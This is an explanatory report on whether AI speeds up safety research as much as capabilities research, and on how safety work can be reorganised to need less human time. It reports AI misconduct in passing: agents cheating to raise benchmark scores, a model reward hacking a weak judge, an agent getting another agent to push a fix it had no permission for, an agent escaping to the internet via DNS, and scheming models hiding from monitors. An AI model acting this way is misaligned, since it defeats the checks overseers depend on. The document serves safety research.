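Under Amdahl's law, gated steps now take up 69% of the time in a capabilities project and 90% in a safety project. Making AI even faster therefore speeds up safety research only a little, and the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research falls toward 0.1/0.3, or one third.

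With σ at 0.5, both speedups are about 60% higher, so the relative pace hardly changes. But the ceilings are now 100 for capabilities research and 11 for safety research, so the gap can grow much more. With σ at 1, neither field has a ceiling, and every further tenfold rise in k multiplies the capabilities speedup by 7.9 and the safety speedup by 5.0.

Easier substitution always speeds up safety research, but it doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up with capabilities research. At k = 20, the relative gap between them is smallest when σ is 1. If AI became fast enough, the same value of σ would give the largest gap.

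### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps σ at zero.

| Assumption | Capabilities speedup | Safety speedup | Safety's relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 6.9 | 3.0 | 43% |
| AI makes automated steps only 3 times faster | 2.5 | 1.9 | 75% |
| Gated share is 0.1 in both fields | 6.9 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Gated share of safety research is 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 60% |
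| Gated share of safety research is 0.5 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 28% |
| Safety work is harder to divide among AI copies | 6.9 | 2.4 | 35% |
| Compute limits both fields equally | 2.9 | 1.8 | 63% |
| Compute limits capabilities research more | 2.9 | 2.4 | 83% |

The row on dividing work assumes that the automated steps are sped up entirely by 400 AI copies working in parallel. At λ = 0.5, the copies make these steps 20 times faster. If λ is only 0.3 in safety research, they make its automated steps six times faster. The safety speedup falls only from 3.0 to 2.4, because most of the remaining time was already in gated steps. If σ were 1, the lower λ would reduce the safety speedup much more, from 8.1 to 3.5.

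The comparison also depends on how strongly compute limits each field. Greenblatt's formula gives labor an exponent of 0.55, so if labor becomes 6.9 times faster and experiment compute stays the same, capabilities research goes only 2.9 times as fast. If safety research depends less on compute, so that its labor has an exponent of 0.8, it goes 2.4 times as fast, which nearly closes the gap. In these rows, the gated shares are shares of people's working time and exclude waiting for experiments.

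The compute limit can reverse the result. With σ at 0.5, the speedups become 3.7 for capabilities research and 3.5 for safety research. With σ at 1, they become 4.4 and 5.4, so safety research gains ground. Varying the labor exponent within the range that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible can also change which field speeds up more. Under Amdahl's law, an exponent of 0.3 would cut the capabilities speedup to 1.8, below safety's 2.4, while 0.7 would raise it to 3.9.

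But a shortage of compute limits how far safety research falls behind only until the company buys more. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. If a company tripled the experiment compute of both fields on top of the growth it had already planned, the speedup would rise from 2.9 to 4.7 for capabilities research and from 2.4 to 3.0 for safety research. If it gave all the extra compute to capabilities research, safety research would fall to about half the capabilities pace.

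### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gated share of capabilities research | 0.1 | Indirect estimate from one company's progress |
| Gated share of safety research | 0.3 | Guess |
| Speedup of automated steps (k) | 20 | Guess, though AI has exceeded it on some coding tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0 to 1 | Indirect estimates from coding, none for safety research |
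| Parallelization penalty (λ) | 0.5 and 0.3 | Forecasters' assumptions and studies of human research |
| Labor exponent in capabilities research | 0.55 | One researcher's estimate |
| Labor exponent in safety research | 0.8 | Guess |

The 10% is the largest gated share that fits Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labor gain at Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains much of the company's progress, the share could be as high as 40%. With gated shares of 40% for capabilities research and 30% for safety research, safety research would speed up more, by a factor of 3.0 compared with 2.3 for capabilities research.

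Most people also report much smaller gains than k = 20 would imply. The median in METR's survey was a threefold gain in speed. That figure covers whole jobs, so it can't be used directly as k, but it is a reason to take the k = 3 row seriously for ordinary users of AI, even if AI companies are further ahead.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labor and compute can replace each other at four AI labs, but two ways of specifying the model give very different answers. There is only a hint that labor matters more for safety research. In August 2026, Anthropic described work on fixing alignment failures as "still bottlenecked by human researcher time", including time spent running experiments and checking whether fixes work elsewhere. This supports a high labor exponent for this kind of safety work, but it doesn't establish that the exponent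 is 0.8.

Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. They point out that a model that hides its misbehavior can make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. A company could therefore fall behind on safety without noticing if its safety scores kept rising.

### A forecast for ten research areas

Averages for a whole field also hide large differences between its parts. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. It predicts the order, but not the dates, in which AI will make progress in each area ten times as fast as with today's tools. The author thinks the order would be roughly the same for any speedup between 2 and 30.

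Each area has a score from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, and a higher score means that AI should speed up the area more easily. The overall score is a weighted average of the seven.

| Research area | Field | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
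| Creating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (further training of a model after its main training run) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (preventing harm even if a model is misaligned) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better algorithms for the main training run | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | Safety | 4.76 |
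| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area, so the author expects most capabilities research to reach a tenfold speedup first. The exception is the search for better algorithms for the main training run, which needs so much compute that extra labor helps less. The scores only rank the areas, so averages of 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety don't mean that capabilities research will go 24% faster.

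The averages for each factor show where the difference comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
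| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities researchers get much better feedback but safety researchers depend much less on compute. Doubling the weight on compute would bring the averages to 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety. The forecast therefore has the same weakness as the earlier calculation, since both depend heavily on how much compute limits capabilities research.

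The risk of scheming matters less than it might seem. Without that factor, capabilities research still leads by 6.3 to 5.4.

#### Can one person score a whole field?

The author spent about a week on the forecast, skimmed papers from each area and then combined personal ratings with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The author chose the weights, and the author's own ratings count for about 63% of each combined score. The chatbots' ratings may add little independent evidence, because the chatbots were trained on much of the same published discussion. The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest, and the third and fourth areas differ by only 0.01.

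The post says that its conclusions are sensitive to the weights. It also leaves out how well the work divides among many researchers, where the work has to wait for people, what happens when AI automates only part of the work, and whether researchers move to other areas. The first two are especially serious omissions here because they determine λ and much of the gated share. A safety area could score well on all seven factors even if its research has to wait months for a decision.

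One reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The forecast covers improvements to today's language models, but not the kind of discovery that produced the transformer or the experiments that revealed what larger models could do. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advances came from a different approach.

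Another objection is that the nearly equal scores for task length don't reflect an advantage that safety research could have. Once AI can reliably finish week-long tasks, capabilities researchers may need a week to find out whether a new version is better, unless they find a quicker substitute. Many safety tests could still take minutes or hours.

Researchers in each area would provide better evidence. The author suggests asking them what they did in their last project, how long each task took and which tasks AI could do. In a pilot interview, specific questions like these worked better than asking for a rating of "data availability" from 1 to 10, the method the forecast uses.

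The order matters because one field could be far ahead before the other speeds up. In one of the post's scenarios, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. If alignment research stayed at its old pace during those two years, it would make two years of progress while capabilities research made 20. Even if both fields then moved at the same speed, the 18-year difference would remain.

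### Do human and AI work add up or multiply?

The comparison so far treats people as a source of delay, but their skill could also determine how much AI's work is worth. Another forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two ways to think about this.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AI, so the value of all that research scales with their understanding.

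Suppose people now contribute one unit and AI will later contribute 20. If the contributions add, the total is 21, and doubling the human contribution raises it to 22, a gain of about 5%. If they multiply, the total is 20, and doubling the human contribution raises it to 40.

The two models therefore have opposite implications for today's research. If contributions are additive, most work done now will matter little once AI can do far more of it, and it might be better to focus on getting useful work out of future AI safely. If they are multiplicative, researchers who develop a deep understanding of a problem now will get much more out of AI later. In that case, the post favors ambitious ideas because the next generation of AI is less likely to make them obsolete.

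The additive model treats human and AI work as perfect substitutes, and the multiplicative model resembles a Cobb-Douglas production function. Neither has a ceiling, so both are more optimistic than Amdahl's law. The post calls people's capacity to oversee AI the key bottleneck, but the multiplicative model doesn't fully capture that. In that model, a researcher who supervises 20 times as much work gets the full benefit, even if they no longer have time to read it.

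Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers partly fit both models. Once people had chosen the benchmarks for the ten alignment failures, the agents did about equally well with and without human starting ideas, which fits the additive model. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents' scores would have meant little if people hadn't kept repairing the scoring. That fits the multiplicative model, in which poor supervision makes a large amount of AI work nearly worthless.

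A commenter doubted that people's knowledge of a particular problem would remain the bottleneck for long. The bottleneck might instead be that a company has an AI that could solve the problem but can't use it safely. Better methods of oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, would then help with every problem. The author replied that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can tell whether a new method makes it safe to use a stronger model. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the safety team is equally worried about two plans for using an AI. But the answer would again depend on the team's understanding, which is the multiplicative model's main point.

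### When does a slower pace matter?

A gap between the two fields is dangerous only if capabilities research creates a need for safety work faster than safety researchers can meet it. This is most likely if every new model requires more safety work. In the program Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps people align the next, and each round ends with a new estimate of the chance that the next model isn't scheming.

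Suppose that before AI sped up research, a new generation of models appeared every 12 months and its safety work took nine months. With the speedups from the original calculation, a new generation appears every 1.7 months, but its safety work takes 3.0 months. Safety researchers fall about 1.3 months further behind with each generation, and after ten generations they are more than a year behind.

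If the safety work had originally taken only four months, it would now take 1.3 months and still finish in time. The same is true of any safety work that originally took up to 5.2 months, or 43% of the original time between generations. A company with little safety work to do can therefore tolerate a large difference in speed, at least until the work for each generation grows.

There is reason to expect the gap to grow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes. This is the author's intuition, not a measurement.

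Some safety work also has to happen while a particular generation of models is the newest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, forecasting progress and auditing models for hidden goals. Faster development leaves less time for this work at each level of capability. Competition can also draw people and AI labor away from safety work and into capabilities research.

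If a rule makes release wait for the safety work, the gap delays releases instead of leaving released models without enough evidence.

#### A deadline for safety knowledge

A slower pace also matters when safety researchers must finish a set amount of work by a fixed date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. At full speed, development from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months, so the company can take at most 30 months.

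Without any safety research, the danger from using the final model would be 57 times the limit. The company must halve the danger at least 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57. If it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all the required halvings would take 17.2 months. That leaves some room before the deadline, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

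At full speed, the company spends only 5% of its compute on safety and achieves about 2.2 halvings in 18 months. Over the same period, capabilities research becomes 28 times as fast, but safety research with the same share of compute produces the same protection every month. The scenario therefore assumes a much larger gap than the one calculated with Amdahl's law.

But the company could still meet its deadline even if safety research falls behind capabilities research. If AI made safety research three times as productive from the start, the same 5% of compute would yield about 6.7 halvings in 18 months, which is more than the minimum of 5.8, even though capabilities research would speed up far more. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee that the company stays below the limit, because training a stronger model adds danger and the limit applies every month.

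Gan also describes a plan that works under less favorable assumptions. The company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan meets both requirements if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, but customers get no service until development ends.

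These numbers come from one scenario, based mainly on judgments by the AI Futures Project and on Gan's own assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity figure so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That reduction is therefore an input to the model and doesn't show that a pause would work so well.

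Slowing capabilities research also carries risk in this model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, distinguishes the danger of training a stronger AI model from the danger of using an existing one. A pause gives safety researchers time to learn things that also protect later AI models, but the current one remains a danger every month. Pausing early adds little danger in Gan's scenario because the first AI model is much less dangerous than the last. If safety research were unproductive, or if its results didn't carry over to later AI models, the extra months would add exposure but little protection.

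## How can safety research be reorganized to need less human time?

Faster AI does little to speed up a project when most of the time is spent waiting for people. In the previous section's main example, AI makes the automated steps of safety research 20 times faster, but a gated share of 0.3 limits the overall speedup to 3.0. If AI made those steps 40 times faster, the overall speedup would rise only to 3.1. If researchers instead halved the gated share to 0.15, it would rise to 5.2.

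### Finding the longest wait

To shrink the gated share, a team has to know where its projects get delayed. It can log how long each step sat in a queue, how long the work took and who did it. The invented log below covers a 40-day project that tests whether a training method makes a model more honest.

| Step | Days in the queue | Days of work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | 11 | 3 | Two senior researchers |
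| Coding and data analysis | 0 | 2 | AI |
| Reviewing the code | 3 | 1 | An engineer |
| Running the tests | 1 | 4 | Computers |
| Reading the transcripts | 1 | 8 | The research team |
| Judging the result | 4 | 2 | The same two senior researchers |

The project's longest wait is the 11 days before its two senior researchers find time to choose a measure, and it later waits another four days for them. If they reserved time in advance, the project would take 25 days instead of 40, while AI that worked twice as fast would save one day.

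The team then has to look at the log again, because the biggest delay is now the eight days of reading transcripts. People are working that whole time, so a better schedule won't help, and they need a way to read less. The log should also record which steps overlap. If the engineer reviewed the code while the tests were running, a faster review wouldn't end the project any sooner.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, speeding up Claude could make a session at most 1.25 times as fast, while answering it instantly could make it five times as fast. The figure probably overstates how much waiting slows research, because a researcher may run several sessions at once or leave one open overnight. Researchers could use a log to distinguish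 these harmless waits from the ones that delay a result.

What to change depends on what people are doing while the project waits.

| The project waits for people to | The team can try |
|---|---|
| Judge every attempt at a fix | Turning the question into a measured task |
| Review every piece of work | AI review first, with human spot checks |
| Weigh a long, complicated argument | Splitting the judgment into smaller parts |
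| Check a proof or a critical program | Machine-checked proofs |
| Agree on what to do about a result | Decision rules written in advance |
| Study the results of many large experiments | Small models first |

### Turning a question into a measured task

People can judge a good benchmark once and then have a program score every attempt. A research team writes down the behavior it worries about, chooses several tests that would reveal it, hides at least one of them from the AI agents, and sets rules against cheating. The agents then search for a fix, and people examine the best one. Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures worked this way, and the agents never had to wait for a person during the search.

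Building a benchmark saves researchers time only if the agents make enough attempts. Suppose a researcher needs two hours to judge one attempt and 200 hours to build a benchmark. The benchmark then saves time after 100 attempts. In the August study, the agents made about 150 attempts for each failure.

frmsaul argues that people can give such tasks even to AI they don't trust, because anyone can check a score. But agents in Anthropic's April study raised their scores by cheating, so people can rely on this only if they protect the scoring. They also still have to decide what to measure. To help AI get better at that choice, Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research itself.

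Some questions are hard to study this way. frmsaul's examples include some kinds of robustness against attackers and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. An attacker can invent an attack that no test covers, and researchers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The agents may also keep raising a score after it stops tracking the behavior people care about.

### AI review first, human checks where they matter

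People can't read everything AI produces. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. If people took a sixth as long to check the agents' work as the agents took to do it, checking would fill almost the entire human workday.

Anthropic has AI review every proposed change to its own code, while people review only some of them. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes how Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for code that is critical or subject to regulation. Several AI reviewers read each change, each looking for a particular kind of problem. The company logs the reasons for every automatic approval, and people check a sample that favors riskier changes.

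A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which a person has to approve its comments until staff trust it. Staff also test it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the other two thirds would have got past both the engineers and the AI. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many bugs remain. Clinton says that using several narrow reviewers prevents shared blind spots. That claim seems too strong if the reviewers are all Claude models, which may miss the same things even when they look for different problems.

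One incident shows why people still need to approve some actions. Anthropic has an agent that investigates system failures but doesn't have permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what agents can access and do, including through other agents, instead of relying on the instructions they are given.

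A safety team could organize its research in the same way. AI would review every result, and people would check each one that could affect a release decision, plus a random sample of the rest.

#### What a random sample can show

Suppose AI produces 1,000 results, 2% of them are flawed, and people check 50 at random. The sample contains one flawed result on average, but the chance that it contains none is about 36% (0.98^50).

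If people check 50 of 1,000 results and find one flaw, their best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 10%. A larger sample would narrow this range but wouldn't show which of the unchecked results are wrong. At a 2% error rate, about 19 of the 950 unchecked results are flawed. Each of these had only a 5% chance of being in the sample, and people would have to check 900 results to have a 90% chance of catching any particular one. Sampling can therefore help a team decide whether a body of work is reliable overall, but people still need to check any result that matters individually.

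Sampling also misses flaws that reviewers can't recognize. If they recognize only half the flaws in the sample, the error rate will seem to be about 1%, and the chance of finding no flaws rises to about 60%. Even if they checked all 1,000 results, they would miss ten flawed ones. If every flaw comes from a mistaken assumption that the reviewers share, they will find no flaws however large the sample is.

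People also need a random sample to estimate an error rate. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. AI filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts before people see them. This is a sensible way to find serious cases, but it doesn't show how many the monitors miss. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If only one in 100,000 of those contained serious misbehavior, a sample of 50 would almost never include a case.

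#### Checking whether people understand the work

Reviewers may also approve work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing for this directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain the design, the process and the findings without AI generating their answers. At least one person would have to understand each important part, but nobody would need to understand everything.

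A small number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If people would fail to explain a quarter of the projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail to explain only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects at random, to follow trends, and others because of warning signs such as a lack of human review.

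These audits take human time, since the auditors have to study the work before a meeting that might last 90 minutes. They could still save time overall if the company no longer had to review everything. They don't establish that the research is correct, because a team can understand its work thoroughly and still share a mistaken assumption with the auditors.

### Splitting a judgment into parts people can check

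Some arguments are too long or technical for one person to assess as a whole. In AI debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and point out the flaws in each other's case. A judge then only has to decide who is right about the disputed points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether reading an AI debate helps people correct their judgments, with 507 participants across several experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate of at most about 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy didn't improve.

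The debates helped, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but took more human time.

Using AI as the judge would save far more time, but the results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

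Debate can also give AI better feedback during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also played a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model trained on correct answers.

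In early tests, though, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words per critique fixed this but left less room to explain a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge. The researchers also relied on the known answers to math problems to measure whether the judge was right, so they couldn't do the same for a safety question without a known answer.

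#### How much human checking does a debate need?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyzes how little of a debate transcript a judge can inspect and still reach the right answer, and concludes that, in theory, even complex tasks may need few human judgments.

But people make mistakes when they check things, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two error rates for each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If a conclusion depends on 20 checks and people get each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. If two people did each check and a third settled any disagreement, the chance would rise to about 98%, provided their mistakes were independent. This would slightly more than double the human time.

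Splitting a judgment may also leave parts that are hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model provides about whether the next model is scheming. Splitting helps as long as each part is easier than the original judgment, and they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. The answers to the parts also have to be combined. Existing methods mostly treat a conclusion as a chain of logical steps, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that could all be wrong for the same reason.

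Two other ideas would reduce how much material people have to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AI systems that cooperate to narrow a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new papers. To score the condensed version, a second AI would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. But if the original research shared a mistaken assumption, an accurate summary would repeat it and could still score well.

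All of this may become harder as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. For the same gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised AI, debate had the highest success rate, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised AI became stronger.

### Machine-checked proofs

If a claim is precise enough, someone can state it in a formal language, have AI search for a proof, and have a program verify every step. Nobody has to read the proof, however long it is. The program would reject the convincing but false mathematical arguments that AI can write, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the errors of current models.

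People still have to read the formal statement and its assumptions to check that they match what the team meant. Suppose a company wants to keep an agent off the live internet, and proves that the agent's web requests can reach only a stored copy of the web. Even if the proof is flawless, the agent could still reach the internet another way. OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot in September through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.

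Proofs suit the software around a model much better than questions about the model's goals, because a team can define which files a program is allowed to open but can't yet define scheming precisely enough to prove that a model isn't doing it.

### Deciding before the results arrive

A finished experiment may sit for days while people discuss how to act on its results. They can have much of this discussion while the experiment is running and write down what they will do for each possible result.

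Suppose a team tests a model in 1,000 situations where it might lie. A simple rule would be to retrain the model if it lies more than ten times. But a model that lies in 1% of such situations would exceed this limit about 42% of the time by chance, so two identical tests could easily lead to opposite decisions. A better rule has a middle range:

| Number of lies | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | The project continues |
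| 6 to 15 | People examine the results and decide |
| 16 or more | The team retrains the model |

A model with a true rate of 0.2% would have about a 98% chance of passing without a meeting, and one with a rate of 3% would have a more than 99% chance of going back for retraining. People would spend their time mainly on the unclear cases, so if 15 of 20 experiments had clear results, the team would need five meetings instead of 20.

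OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities already works partly like this, because it specifies the safeguards for each capability level before a model reaches it. Bodkin and colleagues want similar commitments for comprehension audits. A failed audit would pause every release that depends on the audited work until the people responsible could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. They know of no AI company that has published such a rule, so there is no evidence yet about how well it works or how much time it would take.

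A rule covers only the results that its writers foresaw. If the model tells no lies but writes that it suspects it is being tested, the rules in the table above let the project continue, so a person has to notice that it should stop. Clear rules can also miss the larger risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the broader risk that worries people.

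### Small models first

Teams can use small experiments to decide which ideas deserve a large test and close human attention. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, ten of which would work on a large model. A small-model test passes 80% of the ideas that would work and 20% of the others, so 26 go forward, including eight good ones. A second test on a medium-sized model, equally accurate and with independent errors, leaves about ten ideas, about six of them good. People now have the results of about ten large tests to interpret instead of 100, but the team has lost about four of the ten good ideas.

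The calculation depends on the assumption that small-model results predict large-model results. The August methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but the April method had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

Results from small models may transfer less well for the most serious risks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that relies on such clues could pass every small-scale test but fail on a model that hides them. A small model may also be unable to scheme, in which case experiments on it can't show whether a method prevents scheming. People therefore have to decide whether the small model has the problem they want to study before they let AI run hundreds of experiments on it.

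### Using AI to improve the checks

Better organization still leaves people with the conceptual questions that no experiment can settle directly. Carlsmith proposes using AI to improve how people check the answers. Once companies had automated empirical safety research, they would have the AIs work on checking methods, for example by comparing thousands of versions of debate or looking for signs of deception inside a model. People would then use the best methods to check AI's conceptual work.

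Researchers can test such methods on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are easy for experts but hard for everyone else. Non-experts try to judge the answers using one of the methods, and the experts' answers show whether it helped. In another proposal, one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them, which would reveal what kinds of errors get through.

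Carlsmith accepts that this is harder for conceptual questions, because experts often disagree about the answers. Researchers would have to hope that what they learn on easier questions carries over. They can get some evidence of whether it does by training an AI on problems of one difficulty and testing it on slightly harder ones that people can still check.

One reader of the proposal pointed out that this test may not distinguish an AI that has learned to recognize good research from one that has learned to recognize research that *looks* good to people. The two may give the same answers on every problem people can check and differ only on harder problems, where nobody could tell which AI was right. A scheming AI could also behave well on the problems it knew people could check. Carlsmith's plan therefore needs reliable ways to detect scheming, and he wants automated researchers to work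 on those too.

The plan would still need some human time. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges but only 507 from people. AI researchers could run many more experiments with AI judges, but to learn whether a method helps *people* judge better, they would have to wait for people to try it.
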